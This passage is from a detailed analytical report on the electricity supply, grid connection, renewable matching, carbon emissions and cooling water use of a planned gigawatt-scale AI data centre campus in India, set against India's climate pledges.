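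### Why a gigawatt is a different task

Rajshekhar found that Indian data centre companies are dividing into two groups that buy power differently. Specialist operators mostly build sites of no more than 100 MW. According to Magazine, they rely on the state grid under long-term agreements, keep diesel for emergencies, and contract a growing amount of renewable power. A few conglomerates that can secure land, water and electricity on a large scale, such as Adani and Reliance, develop the gigawatt sites. The head of a Bangalore data centre firm expected about ten of these conglomerates to work with the global hyperscalers, and about a hundred specialists to share some 30% of the market.

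HyperVault's opening phase of 100 MW could probably connect to an existing grid at 220 kilovolts (kV), a voltage at which a single circuit can typically carry around 200 MW. A site drawing 1,300 MW would need several circuits at 400 kV, with enough spare capacity to keep running if one fails, and most likely a new substation. HyperVault plans to grow in phases of 100 to 200 MW, but it can't plan its grid connection one phase at a time, because if the first phase uses the last spare capacity at the nearest substation, the second may have to wait for a new one.

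Generation is just as hard to arrange. The Bangalore executive told Rajshekhar that no single generator would supply 1 GW, so the operator has to combine several. The executive also said that a site running only on solar would need about 5 GW of panels, plus storage. That figure is consistent with the capacity factor used in the next part, at which 3.8 GW of solar would generate as much electricity in a year as a 1 GW site uses in the reference case, and 4.7 GW would be enough if the computers always ran at full load. At around four acres per megawatt, 3.8 GW of solar would cover about 15,000 acres, compared with 264 acres for HyperVault's whole Hyderabad campus.

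Indian states have taken different approaches to supplying data centres. Andhra Pradesh granted the Google and Adani data centre at Visakhapatnam its own distribution licence, so it can buy power wholesale and manage its own supply. Uttar Pradesh has a similar provision in a draft policy. Telangana and Tamil Nadu keep data centres as customers of the state distributors but offer them supply from two locations, and Telangana also promises to exempt them from planned power cuts. HyperVault's two-substation design fits the Telangana model well.

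A licence gives the operator more freedom, but not necessarily a greener supply. Rajshekhar points out that a licensed data centre could buy from solar farms without buyers, but equally from idle gas plants or underused coal plants. An executive in the battery industry told Rajshekhar that distributors had not been signing contracts, whereas data centres are "bankable customers". Sinha similarly says that central agencies have auctioned many renewable projects whose power no state has yet agreed to take. HyperVault might therefore find a willing seller of clean power quickly, even if the transmission lines take longer.

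Storage for a gigawatt will take longer to build. Tata Power is building about 1,000 MW of pumped storage, which uses spare electricity to pump water uphill and generates power when the water runs back down. Sinha expected the first of three units in early 2029, after the planned opening of HyperVault's first phase, and said one unit already had a buyer. He named Tata Steel and other steel and cement makers as prospective customers for the other two. In November, Tata Power's board approved another 1,800 MW in Maharashtra for Rs 11,871 crore, according to Business Standard's *Tata Power Q2 profit rises 33% to ₹1,652 cr* (2026). These plants could help with later phases of a gigawatt campus, but not the first.

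### Annual and hourly matching

Annual matching compares a site's total electricity use over a year with the total output of its contracted plants. If a site uses 911 gigawatt-hours (GWh, 1,000 MWh) and its contracted wind and solar plants generate 911 GWh, it is fully matched, even if much of the output came at noon and much of the use at midnight. Hourly matching makes the same comparison in each of the year's 8,760 hours, so a surplus in one hour can't offset a shortfall in another. A site can be 100% matched on an annual basis but less than 50% matched on an hourly basis.

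Neither company has said what standard "powered by green energy" is meant to meet. Most corporate claims of 100% renewable power are based on annual matching, so annual matching is the safer assumption.

Indian rules help a buyer pass the annual test without storage. Under an arrangement called banking, a buyer can feed surplus solar power into the grid and draw the same amount later, usually within the month and for a fee. Banking helps with the buyer's bill, but it doesn't store any electricity, so the power used at night comes from whichever plants are running then.

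### A worked supply mix for the first 100 MW

The calculation uses the site's demand of 911 GWh a year and a capacity factor for each technology. The capacity factor is average output as a share of the maximum, like the plant load factor of a coal plant.

The calculation assumes that solar plants generate 27.5% of what they would produce at full output all year. This figure is based on Tata Power (2026), which expects its new 100 MW plant at Kayathar in Tamil Nadu, whose panels turn to follow the sun, to generate 240.63 million kWh a year. It is a company forecast for a good site, so it is on the high side. For wind, the calculation assumes 35%, which is reasonable for new turbines at a windy Indian site but is not taken from a particular project.

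Each megawatt of solar yields about 2.41 GWh a year and each megawatt of wind about 3.07 GWh. To pass the annual test, the site would therefore need 379 MW of solar alone, 297 MW of wind alone, or 189 MW of solar with 149 MW of wind if each supplied half the energy. Curtailment of 5% would raise the solar-only figure to 399 MW.

The hourly test assumes that solar can carry the load for 11 hours of an average day and contributes nothing in the other 13, and that wind blows evenly through the day. From June to September, when there is more cloud and wind, it assumes that solar runs at 22% of capacity and wind at 55%. In the other eight months, it assumes about 30% for solar and 25% for wind, which keeps the annual averages unchanged. It also assumes that a battery returns 85% of the energy put into it.

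| | Solar only | Half solar, half wind | Same wind, more solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 379 MW | 189 MW | 242 MW |
| Wind capacity | none | 149 MW | 149 MW |
| Annual output as a share of use | 100% | 100% | 114% |
| Use met hour by hour, without a battery | 46% | 73% | 73% |
| Gap on an average night, June–September | 1,350 MWh | 290 MWh | 290 MWh |
| Gap on an average night, October–May | 1,350 MWh | 870 MWh | 870 MWh |
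| Most a battery could usefully deliver per night | 1,350 MWh | 540 MWh | 870 MWh |
| Annual use still met by the grid, with that battery | 8% | 9% | none on average days |

Solar alone passes the annual test but leaves more than half of the site's electricity use unmet. A battery of about 1,350 MWh would cover the rest for most of the year. During the monsoon, however, the panels don't produce enough to run the site by day and refill the battery, so the grid has to supply an average of 26 MW.

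Adding wind halves the gap and moves it to another season. In the monsoon, wind supplies most of the load overnight, and the solar surplus easily covers the rest. From October to May the wind drops, and the plants fall short by about 330 MWh a day, even with a battery. Another 53 MW of solar would close this gap on an average day. The battery would then need to deliver 870 MWh a night, and the plants would generate 14% more over the year than the site used, a surplus HyperVault would have to sell or waste.

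Output on the worst days would be well below these averages. If wind and solar together produced half their usual output for three days between October and May, the third mix would fall short by about 3,500 MWh, four times what the battery holds. Batteries large enough to cover a few such spells a year would be very expensive, so almost any practical plan keeps a grid connection for those days. A claim of 90% hourly matching would be ambitious but believable, while 100% from wind, solar and batteries alone would need a detailed explanation.

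The estimate is most sensitive to wind output. If turbines averaged 30% of their capacity rather than 35%, the site would need 173 MW of them instead of 149 MW to generate the same amount of electricity. If the wind strengthened after dark, the site would need a smaller battery. A proper study would use a year of hourly measurements from the actual plants.

For the full gigawatt, the third mix comes to about 2.4 GW of solar, 1.5 GW of wind and a battery that delivers 8,700 MWh a night. Tata Power had a total of about 7 GW of large renewable plants operating in August 2026.

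### No disclosed contract or grid connection

No power contract for HyperVault is public, with Tata Power or any other supplier, and no authority has announced a grid connection for it at Anakapalli, Pune or Hyderabad. The evidence so far consists of stated intentions and the fact that TCS and Tata Power both belong to the Tata group.

Tata Power is the obvious supplier. Outlook Business' *TCS Signs Up with TPG for ₹18,000 Cr Data Centre Play* reports that Krithivasan counted the group's renewable power business among TCS's advantages. But Nanda said on the October call that group companies would have to bid against outsiders for HyperVault's main contracts.

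In October 2026 Tata Power said it had a data centre "opportunity pipeline" of more than 2.8 GW, with 29 workstreams across 18 operators, according to Rediff's *Tata Power Powers India's Data Centre Boom* (2026). HyperVault may well be one of the 18. But the 2.8 GW figure does not measure confirmed sales, and it includes transmission and distribution work as well as renewable energy.

Tata Power's recent projects do not settle the matter either. The Kayathar plant serves three other Tata businesses, TP Solar, Tata Electronics and Tata Realty, which shows that the group can dedicate a solar farm to its own companies. In July 2026 Tata Power (2026) announced that it had broken ground on 800 MW of renewables in Andhra Pradesh, the state where TCS reportedly has its Anakapalli land. The shared location is weak evidence of a deal.

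Andhra Pradesh has the most detailed grid plan of the candidate states. Telangana Today's *Andhra Pradesh plans 15 GW transmission network for data centres* (2026) describes a network at 765, 400 and 220 kV for 16 data centre projects around Visakhapatnam, and a new 400/220 kV substation at Rambilli. Several of the places, including Rambilli and Achyutapuram, are in Anakapalli district. State officials listed HyperVault among the companies that had made investment proposals, while Ilyas's *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand* (2026) lists it among those "showing interest". Neither description means that HyperVault has a grid connection. Both accounts date from June, before the press reported the land deal.

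The timing may not suit HyperVault. The state aims to support 15 GW by 2034, but a first phase at Anakapalli could be ready in early 2028 and would depend on whichever lines the state builds first. The 15 GW total also looks too high. *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the 16 projects' IT load as 9.1 GW, so the total implies about 65% on top for cooling, losses and other needs. At HyperVault's target PUE of 1.3, the same computers would need 11.8 GW. Excess capacity is safer for the data centres than a shortage, but someone has to pay for the unused lines.

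TCS did not name an electricity supplier, substation or connection date for Hyderabad in its September announcement. The Pune land has no announced connection either. The large grid upgrade under way in Maharashtra is around Mumbai. Domain-b's *Tata Power builds 2.8 GW data centre pipeline* (2026) reports that it is a Rs 15,000 crore expansion. The upgrade would help a site in Navi Mumbai, which HyperVault once considered, but would do little for Pune.

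The lack of an announced power contract is not in itself worrying, because solar farms take less time to build than data centres of this size. HyperVault could sign in early 2027 and still have power for a 2028 opening, unless the plants need new transmission lines or the plan depends on wind.

Other developers disclose their contracts at this stage. Digital Edge, a data centre company based in Singapore, named both the seller and the amount in February 2026 when it agreed to buy up to 83 MW of solar power for the first phase of a 350 MW campus in Navi Mumbai (Digital Edge, 2026). Outsiders can use those two facts to check the claim. At Kayathar's capacity factor, 83 MW would generate about 200 GWh a year, or 22% of what HyperVault's first phase would use in the reference case.

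### How to check the green energy promise

Five documents would do most of the work of proving the promise. The first two should exist before the site opens.

1. **A power purchase agreement** that names the plants, their capacity, their starting dates and the site they serve. A contract for 100 MW of solar may sound like a match for a 100 MW data centre, but it would cover only 26% of the reference case's annual use.
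2. **Grid approvals** for both ends: a connection for the data centre, with its capacity and the two substations, and permission for the generators to send power to it.
3. **Proof of ownership and consumption**, if HyperVault claims captive status. The shareholding should be at least 26%, and the yearly accounts should show that the users took at least 51% of the output.
4. **Hourly meter readings** from the plants, the battery and the data centre, for a full year. Monthly totals can hide every night of the year.
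5. **A certificate record** showing that HyperVault or OpenAI cancelled the green certificates for the power they claimed, so that nobody else could claim it too.

The earliest sign of failure would be a data centre that opens on ordinary supply from the state distributor, with no firm date for the renewable plants. A short delay would be forgivable because transmission lines are often finished late. If the plants still had no contract or site a year after the opening, the delay would seem more likely to be deliberate.

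Another sign would be a claim that cites a legal minimum. Rajshekhar reports that Maharashtra has cut its clean energy requirement for data centres to 51%. A site in Pune could meet that standard while taking almost half its electricity from coal.

The cheapest way for HyperVault to call the site 100% renewable on the annual test would be to buy certificates alone, without adding a solar panel, turbine or battery. In India, a renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and the generator can sell it separately from the electricity. HyperVault could buy all its power from the distributor and add 911,000 certificates a year. At about Rs 350 each, their approximate price in 2025, they would cost Rs 32 crore, less than 5% of a power bill at Rs 7.5 per kWh. If HyperVault's accounts show a large payment to the state distributor and a small one for certificates,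 it has probably done this.

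## Weighing the load against India's decarbonisation pledges

Certificates would let HyperVault call the site 100% renewable, but the site's effect on India's emissions depends on which power stations run to supply it. India's climate pledges do not cap the emissions of any single user. They apply to the country as a whole, and most concern how much clean generating capacity India builds or how much it emits per rupee of output.

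### What India has pledged

India's best-known pledges date from COP26, the 2021 United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. *National Statement by Prime Minister Shri Narendra Modi at COP26 Summit* sets out five goals. India would take its "non-fossil energy capacity to 500 GW by 2030". By the same year, it would meet half of its energy requirements from renewables, cut its projected emissions by a billion tonnes, and lower the carbon intensity of its economy by 45%. By 2070, it would reach net zero, removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits.

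Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country also sends the UN a formal pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). India's NDC of August 2022 kept the 45% goal, measured from 2005, but left out the 500 GW. It also changed the 50% target from a share of "energy requirements" to a share of installed power capacity, which is much easier to achieve.

India's cabinet approved the newer pledge, for 2035, in March 2026, and the country submitted it on 24 April, according to ThePrint. The pledge's non-fossil part depends on "transfer of technology and low-cost international finance". ThePrint describes NDCs as non-binding and voluntary, so India would face no penalty for missing one.

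| Pledge | Where India made it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GW of non-fossil capacity by 2030 | COP26 speech, 2021 | 267 GW at the end of 2025 |
| Emissions intensity of GDP 45% below 2005 by 2030 | NDC, 2022 | 36% below by 2020 |
| 50% of capacity non-fossil by 2030 | NDC, 2022 | 52.57% in February 2026 |
| Emissions intensity of GDP 47% below 2005 by 2035 | NDC, 2026 | 36% below by 2020 |
| About 60% of capacity non-fossil by 2035 | NDC, 2026 | 52.57% in February 2026 |
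| Forest carbon sink of 3.5–4.0 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2035 | NDC, 2026 | 2.29 billion tonnes by 2021 |
| Net zero by 2070 | COP26 speech, 2021 | Emissions still rising |

India's emissions intensity pledges are undemanding. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves India’s Nationally Determined Contribution (2031-2035)*, intensity fell by 36% between 2005 and 2020, or about 2.9% a year. To be 47% below the 2005 level by 2035, it has to fall by only about 1.25% a year after 2020. If the economy grew by 6.5% a year, emissions could grow by about 5% a year and India would still meet the pledge.

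Climate Action Tracker's *India*, part of an independent project that rates national climate policies, estimates that the country will emit 4.5 to 4.6 billion tonnes in 2030 under current policies and that its 2030 intensity target would allow about 4.8 billion. India could therefore emit some 200 to 300 million tonnes more than projected and still meet the target.

The 60% pledge leaves a lot of room for coal. Down To Earth's *India unveils new UN climate target* gives a projected total capacity of 1,121 GW by 2035–36. The remaining 40% would be 448 GW of fossil capacity, compared with 247 GW at the end of 2025. The government's plan expects a non-fossil share closer to 70%, which would still allow about 90 to 100 GW of additional fossil plants.

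The goal of 500 GW of non-fossil capacity by 2030 is harder. India Energy and Climate Pulse's *India's Emissions Rebound in 2026 Following the 2025 Slowdown* (2026) reports that India added 44.1 GW of renewables from January to October 2026. That brings non-fossil capacity to roughly 311 GW. Reaching 500 GW by the end of 2030 would take 3.8 GW a month, which is below the 2026 pace of 4.4 GW. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, India needs 5 GW a month and is behind.

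### Capacity and generation

Coal made up 43% of India's generating capacity but produced about 70% of its electricity in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker, which draws on NITI Aayog data. Renewables, including large hydro, supplied about 26%. Another passage on the same page puts coal's share of generation at 60%, but 70% is the better figure because nuclear and gas are too small to supply the roughly 14% that would remain.

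Based on these shares, a gigawatt of coal capacity produced about three times as much electricity as an average gigawatt of non-fossil capacity, largely because solar panels generate no power at night.

India's non-fossil share of generation is rising slowly. It reached 34.3% in August 2026, the highest for any month, according to Andrew's *Indian energy and emissions data*. Solar output grew by 34% and wind output by 56% from the previous August, but total demand grew by 12%, so the share rose by only 0.4 percentage points. August is a windy monsoon month, so the share over a full year is lower.

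This difference affects how the OpenAI capacity would appear in India's accounts. If HyperVault matched the full gigawatt with solar over a year, the 3.8 GW of panels would count towards the 500 GW goal and close about 2% of the gap remaining in October 2026. The coal power the site used after dark would not count against the goal.

### The grid emission factor

The grid emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity the grid supplies. The official figures come from the Central Electricity Authority's *CO2 Baseline Database for the Indian Power Sector* (2024), whose version 20 covers the years up to 2023–24. Saur Energy's *CEA's CO2 Baseline Database* gives the average for 2023–24 as 0.727 tonnes per megawatt-hour, or 727 grams per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh).

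The authority issued version 21 in November 2025. For 2024–25, Atlas Institute's *Decarbonizing India's Power Sector* gives a figure of about 0.710, which the calculations below use. IBEF's *India reduced carbon intensity by 7% between FY14-FY24* (2025) reports that a minister told Parliament the figure had fallen from 0.78 in 2014–15 to 0.72 in 2023–24. At that pace it would be about 0.68 in 2028–29, when the first phase might be running, and the grid-average results below would be about 4% lower.

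*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a figure of 670 g/kWh for India from the energy think tank Ember. That is 6% below the 2024–25 figure and 8% below the authority's figure for 2023–24. The gap may come from a different reporting year or method of counting generation. It is too small to change any conclusion here, but the official factor is better for judging a claim against official pledges.

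Their assumptions about computer load and PUE matter more. They estimated that a cluster with 1.31 MW of IT load would emit 13,795 tonnes a year in India. Scaled up to 100 MW, that would be 1.05 million tonnes, over 60% more than the reference case. The figure is higher because they assumed that the computers always run at full load and that the PUE is 1.8, well above HyperVault's target.

### Emissions of the reference case

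The calculation takes three steps.

1. Take the site's annual use, which is 911,000 MWh for the first phase.
2. Find how much of it comes from the grid. Without any clean supply, all of it does. With annual matching, the share is 54% if the plants are all solar and 27% if half the energy comes from wind, using the supply mixes worked out earlier without a battery. With hourly matching at 90%, it is 10%.
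3. Multiply the grid electricity by 0.710 tonnes per MWh. For the unmatched site, 911,000 × 0.710 = 647,000 tonnes.

The last column compares emissions from the full gigawatt with those from the whole Indian power sector. Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026) puts the sector's emissions at 600 to 660 million tonnes per half-year, or about 1,260 million a year.

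| Supply | Grid electricity, 100 MW | CO2 a year, 100 MW | CO2 a year, 1 GW | 1 GW as a share of power-sector emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid average | 911 GWh | 0.65 million tonnes | 6.5 million tonnes | 0.5% |
| Annual matching, solar only | 492 GWh | 0.35 million tonnes | 3.5 million tonnes | 0.3% |
| Annual matching, half wind | 246 GWh | 0.17 million tonnes | 1.7 million tonnes | 0.1% |
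| Hourly matching at 90% | 91 GWh | 0.06 million tonnes | 0.6 million tonnes | 0.05% |
| Hourly matching at 100% | none | none | none | none |

The two rows for annual matching include no credit for the surplus the plants send to the grid at midday. Most companies match annually, so their own accounts would usually show zero for both. A reader can check a claim of "zero emissions" in a HyperVault report against the "location-based" figure, which ignores contracts. That figure should be around 0.65 million tonnes for a first phase running as in the reference case.

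Backup generators hardly affect total CO2 emissions, and local air pollution is a better reason to worry about them. Syed and colleagues write that diesel generators can emit two to three times as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour as the dirtiest national grids, but this looks wrong for large modern sets. A generator that burns a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour emits about 0.67 kg of CO2, slightly less than the Indian grid average. Running the generators through the 12-hour outage described earlier would emit about 1,000 tonnes.

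A gigawatt of data centre load on grid power would produce half a per cent of India's power-sector emissions, a large share for a single customer. It would emit 3.2 million tonnes in six months, equal to nearly a quarter of the sector's increase in the first half of 2026, when emissions rose by 2.3%, or around 14 million tonnes. If all 26.3 GW of the Ministry of Power's projected data centre load ran on grid power, it would emit about 130 million tonnes a year, a tenth of the sector's current total.

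The effect on the intensity pledge depends on how much income stays in India. The country emits a little over 4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and has a GDP of about Rs 350 trillion, an average of roughly 12 tonnes per million rupees. To match that average, a gigawatt campus on grid power would have to add over Rs 50,000 crore to GDP each year, more than the Rs 45,000 crore that Nanda's figures imply it would cost to build. Rent from a passive data centre would be far less. The campus would therefore raise India's emissions intensity, by at most about 0.15%, unless it used mostly clean power or OpenAI's business created a lot of further income in the country.

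Emissions from power stations in India also count towards the country's pledges, even if the data centre's users are abroad. Syed and colleagues compare India with Sweden, where they put grid emissions at 20 g/kWh. The first phase would emit about 18,000 tonnes there. Serving Indian users from Sweden would reduce India's total emissions, but OpenAI would lose the faster responses and local data storage it wants from an Indian site.

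### Average and marginal emissions

The grid average includes dams, reactors and solar farms that would run even without OpenAI's computers. Marginal emissions come from the plants that run more because of the new load. In the short term, these are existing plants with spare capacity. Over several years, they also include plants built or kept open to serve the load.

The Central Electricity Authority publishes both kinds of figure. *Government of India*, a guide to the database by the data vendor Climatiq, describes the combined margin as the simple average of an operating margin and a build margin. The operating margin covers existing plants except those that run regardless of demand, such as hydro and nuclear, and the build margin covers recently built plants. Saur Energy gives the build and combined margins for 2023–24, from which the operating margin can be calculated.

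| Measure, 2023–24 | Tonnes per MWh | 1 GW of IT load, a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grid average | 0.727 | 6.6 million tonnes |
| Operating margin | about 0.96 | 8.7 million tonnes |
| Build margin | 0.552 | 5.0 million tonnes |
| Combined margin | 0.757 | 6.9 million tonnes |

Another official source supports the operating margin, which is close to the emission rate of coal. Coal stations emitted 1,135 million tonnes of CO2 while generating 1,261 TWh in 2023–24, according to a government reply in the Lok Sabha (2024), the lower house of Parliament. That is 0.90 tonnes per MWh generated. Coal plants use around 7% of their output themselves, so they emit about 0.97 tonnes for each MWh they send out.

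The applicable margin depends largely on how well clean supply keeps up with demand, and recent evidence is mixed. Carbon Brief found that clean energy met all of the 7% rise in demand between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. This was the first two-year period in more than 50 years without growth in coal power, which suggests that new demand does not necessarily increase coal use.

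But the flat trend that Carbon Brief described in September may already have ended. The weather was unusually cool and wet in 2025, then hot and dry in 2026. Generation in the first ten months of 2026 was 8.9%, or 139 TWh, higher than in the same months of 2025, according to India Energy and Climate Pulse. Hydro output fell by 13%, and coal plants met most of the extra demand even though solar output grew by 36%. Das (2026) reports in *India's renewable power generation crosses 100 billion units in a quarter* that generation rose by 11% in July to September and that coal stocks at power plants fell significantly.

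Together these findings suggest that coal meets demand that rises faster than planners expected, while clean plants can meet most of the growth that planners have time to prepare for. A data centre's demand is easier to plan for than a heatwave's, but coal could still meet it in the first year or two, particularly if the computers start running before the solar and wind farms do.

### Solar power with nowhere to go

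The answer also changes with the time of day. Indian coal plants cannot regularly run below 55% of their rated capacity, so on sunny days with low demand the grid cannot take all the available solar power, and operators curtail some of it. They also curtail solar when transmission lines are full. India Energy and Climate Pulse notes that battery deployment, which could relieve both problems, is lagging.

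When solar power is curtailed because coal plants can't reduce their output any further, extra demand at midday can use the surplus, with marginal emissions close to zero. If the cause is a full transmission line in Rajasthan, the surplus can't reach a data centre in Hyderabad. In either case, the data centre draws almost as much power at midnight, when the extra electricity comes mainly from coal.

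How much annual matching reduces emissions also depends on curtailment. If solar alone matched the first phase's annual demand, the panels would send 492 GWh of surplus to the grid by day, and the site would draw 492 GWh back, mostly at night. If the power drawn back came from coal at 0.96 tonnes per MWh, it would cause 0.47 million tonnes of emissions. The surplus would offset all of these emissions if it displaced the same amount of coal power. If half of the surplus were curtailed, the site would cause a net 0.24 million tonnes.

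Tata Power estimates industry-wide curtailment at about 5%, so most of a new solar farm's surplus probably displaces coal at present. New farms may be curtailed more than average because they generate when solar output is already high. For now, whether the plants are new matters more than whether their output matches the load hour by hour. Certificates from existing solar farms would displace no coal, and the site would cause about 0.87 million tonnes of emissions a year at coal's emission rate. Hourly matching will become more important as India adds solar and the midday surplus grows.

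OpenAI could reduce the night load without reducing its total computing. If the computers ran at 100% for the 11 solar hours and at 63% for the other 13, they would still average 80%, but the share of electricity used outside solar hours would fall from 54% to 43%. Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of flexibility as an advantage of AI loads. It suits training, which can be delayed, better than answering users' questions in the evening. But shifting the load this way would leave very expensive chips partly idle every night, so OpenAI is unlikely to do it without a strong price signal.

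### The Trombay coal units

The most direct Indian evidence that data centres prolong coal use comes from Mumbai. Singh writes in her News Minute column that coal plants run by Tata and Adani were due to close to cut emissions, but authorities reversed those plans because they thought electricity demand was rising too fast. She cites an investigation by the Guardian and the investigative journalism group SourceMaterial, which found that data centres were the main reason. Tata Power's coal units in the city, at Trombay, have a combined capacity of about 750 MW.

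The column does not quote the documents behind this finding or include a reply from Tata Power, which leaves unclear how much of the forecast demand came from data centres and whether the company disputes the account. Singh also mentions another possible cause, a 2023 government request that utilities across India not retire coal plants until at least 2030 because of rising demand. That policy alone might have kept Trombay open, although data centres would still have been part of the demand behind it.

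At the 65% average load of Indian thermal plants, 750 MW of coal capacity would emit close to 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Keeping Trombay open adds less than that to India's total, because Mumbai would otherwise have imported electricity, some of it from coal plants elsewhere. For people living near Trombay, the extra local pollution is much closer to the plant's full emissions.

HyperVault is not publicly known to have caused the Trombay decision. TCS set it up only in 2025, and none of its three reported land parcels is in Mumbai. Trombay is relevant because it shows how demand forecasts can keep a coal plant open, and because its owner, Tata Power, belongs to the same group as TCS. Tata Power could supply HyperVault with renewable power and also cite data centre growth as a reason to run Trombay. The group's overall effect on emissions would then look very different from HyperVault's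 own.

### Whether constant load prolongs coal

Singh argues that every extra megawatt for AI strengthens the case for keeping coal until renewables are reliable enough. This holds only if coal supplies a good part of the new load and the load changes decisions about which plants to build or close. If the load only makes existing coal plants run a little more for a few years, it raises emissions without keeping coal in use for longer.

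There is good evidence that coal would supply much of the load, and existing plants have plenty of spare capacity. Carbon Brief counts 8.5 GW of new coal capacity over two years in which fossil generation did not grow, so the fleet ran for fewer hours and cost consumers more. Serving the full OpenAI gigawatt would not require a new coal plant, since it would raise the average load of India's 249 GW of thermal plants by only about 0.4 percentage points.

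The effect on closures is less certain. Climate Action Tracker reports that the government has no plans to shut any coal plants before 2030, so a first phase that opens in 2028 could affect only how much coal plants run during its first two years. The data centre could matter more after 2030. India has almost 23 GW of coal capacity under construction and another 107 GW in early planning, and expected data centre demand could help to justify some of the planned capacity. Projections based on developers' proposals are a particular risk, because the owner of a coal plant approved to serve a data centre that is never built would still seek customers for decades.

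Huang and colleagues describe a similar case in the US state of Virginia, where the utility Dominion Energy has said that growth in data centre load, along with other pressures, could require it to postpone some fossil plant closures. This is a planning scenario and does not show that any plant stayed open. They also cite an International Energy Agency projection that non-renewable sources will supply more than half of the additional electricity for data centres worldwide up to 2035. That projection is a weak guide to India, which has more coal and cheaper solar than most of the markets it covers.

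### Whether large buyers finance renewables

The opposing argument is that data centres bring money and long contracts to projects that would otherwise struggle. Huang and colleagues call data centres "anchor loads" for renewables and transmission. A developer with a signed contract from a reliable customer can borrow more cheaply, and a large enough customer can justify a new transmission line. In one of their examples, TPG Rise Climate, an investor in HyperVault, joined Google and the developer Intersect Power in a 2024 plan to put gigawatt-scale data centres next to new renewable plants and batteries.

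The argument holds only if the plants are additional, meaning they would not be built without the buyer. India was already adding more than 4 GW of renewables a month in 2026, so many plants would be built anyway. But according to Tata Power, some auctioned projects still have no state that has agreed to buy their power, and a contract from HyperVault could allow one of them to go ahead. A contract would do little for a project that has a buyer but no transmission line, and another solar farm in a congested area could just increase midday curtailment.

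A wealthy buyer could make the most difference by paying for storage. Climate Action Tracker cites an Ember estimate that solar with batteries could meet up to 90% of India's electricity demand at Rs 5.06 per kWh, compared with Rs 4.78 for existing coal plants. A state distributor that sells to farmers and poor households may refuse to pay the extra Rs 0.28 per kWh. For OpenAI's first phase, the extra cost would be about Rs 26 crore a year before delivery charges, compared with about Rs 4,500 crore to build the data centre, excluding the computers.

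The length of OpenAI's contract also matters, because lenders to Indian solar and wind farms commonly want a buyer for 15 to 25 years. Tata Group has described the agreement only as "multi-year". If OpenAI can leave after five or ten years, HyperVault would have to take on the remaining risk or find another tenant. TCS could afford this, but a cautious finance department might prefer short contracts with existing plants, which would finance very little new capacity.

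The evidence better supports the claim about coal for the site's first years and the claim about renewables for what a determined buyer could achieve later. A single site might have both effects at once, helping to pay for a new wind farm in Andhra Pradesh while giving its distributor a reason to sign another coal contract.

HyperVault has not disclosed a power contract, so the financing argument does not yet apply to it. It would apply if HyperVault signed a contract for power from plants that had not started construction, at a price that included storage, and lenders relied on that contract. But if distributors in Telangana or Andhra Pradesh cited data centres in the demand forecasts they file with state electricity regulators to justify buying more coal power or extending the life of an old coal plant, the load would be prolonging coal use, whatever certificates HyperVault held.

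## Cooling the servers and estimating the water used

The first phase would have to get rid of 104 MW of heat on average in the reference case, and 130 MW with the computers at full load. The amount of water needed depends mainly on how the site releases this heat into the outside air. On TCS's October 2025 investor call, Nanda described how HyperVault would cool the chips but not how the heat would leave the site.

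### From the chip to the outside air

In direct-to-chip liquid cooling, the heat moves in five steps.

1. The processor turns electricity into heat. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, according to Sen (2025), in *Building India’s Data Centres*, and newer chips draw more.
2. A cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside, sits against the processor and passes the heat to the liquid flowing through it.
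3. Pumps push the warm liquid round a closed loop to a coolant distribution unit in or near the row of racks.
4. A heat exchanger in that unit passes the heat to a second loop, which carries water through the building. The two liquids never mix.
5. The second loop takes the heat outdoors, where a cooling tower, a dry cooler or a chiller releases it.

The loop through the racks recirculates the same liquid, so it consumes very little water, mainly through leaks and occasional coolant changes. The flow through the cold plates is still about 116 million litres a day in the reference case, if liquid takes 70% of the computers' heat and warms by 10 °C.

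Cooling consumes water only if the site evaporates it in the fifth step. A company can therefore accurately describe a site as "liquid-cooled" and "closed-loop" while its cooling towers evaporate more than a billion litres a year.

Nanda said HyperVault would use liquid for more than 70% of its cooling and later gave the split as 70% liquid and 30% air. The air-cooled share would be hard to handle if every rack divided its heat that way, because a 240 kW rack would still release 72 kW to the air, six times the total from an ordinary 12 kW rack. Some of the 30% may instead come from separate storage and networking equipment, which would be easier to cool.

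The air entering the computers also has to be fairly cool. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* cites industry guidance that recommends air of up to 80 °F (27 °C). Hyderabad's year-round average, including nights, is about that temperature, so outside air alone would be too warm much of the time. Even if HyperVault cools the chips without evaporating any water, it will need chillers or evaporation to cool the rest of the equipment.

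### Towers, dry coolers and chillers

A cooling tower trickles warm water through a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest returns to the building cooler. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over pipes. A chiller uses a compressor to move heat from cool water into warmer air or water. An air-cooled chiller releases that heat into the air, while a water-cooled chiller sends it to a tower. A hybrid system runs dry in mild weather and evaporates water in hot weather.

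At best, a dry cooler can cool water to a few degrees above the air temperature, and a cooling tower can cool it to a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature. The wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. The drier the air, the further this reading falls below the air temperature.

| System | Water use on site | Electricity use | Limit in Indian weather |
|---|---|---|---|
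| Water-cooled chiller and tower | Highest | Medium | Copes with any weather, but works harder in humid air |
| Tower without a chiller | High | Lowest | Water can't get colder than a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature |
| Dry cooler | Almost none | Low | Too warm on hot afternoons unless the chips accept warm liquid |
| Hybrid | Low over a year, high on hot days | Low to medium | Needs most water in the hottest weeks |
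| Air-cooled chiller | Almost none | Highest | Copes with heat, but uses most power and loses capacity on the hottest days |

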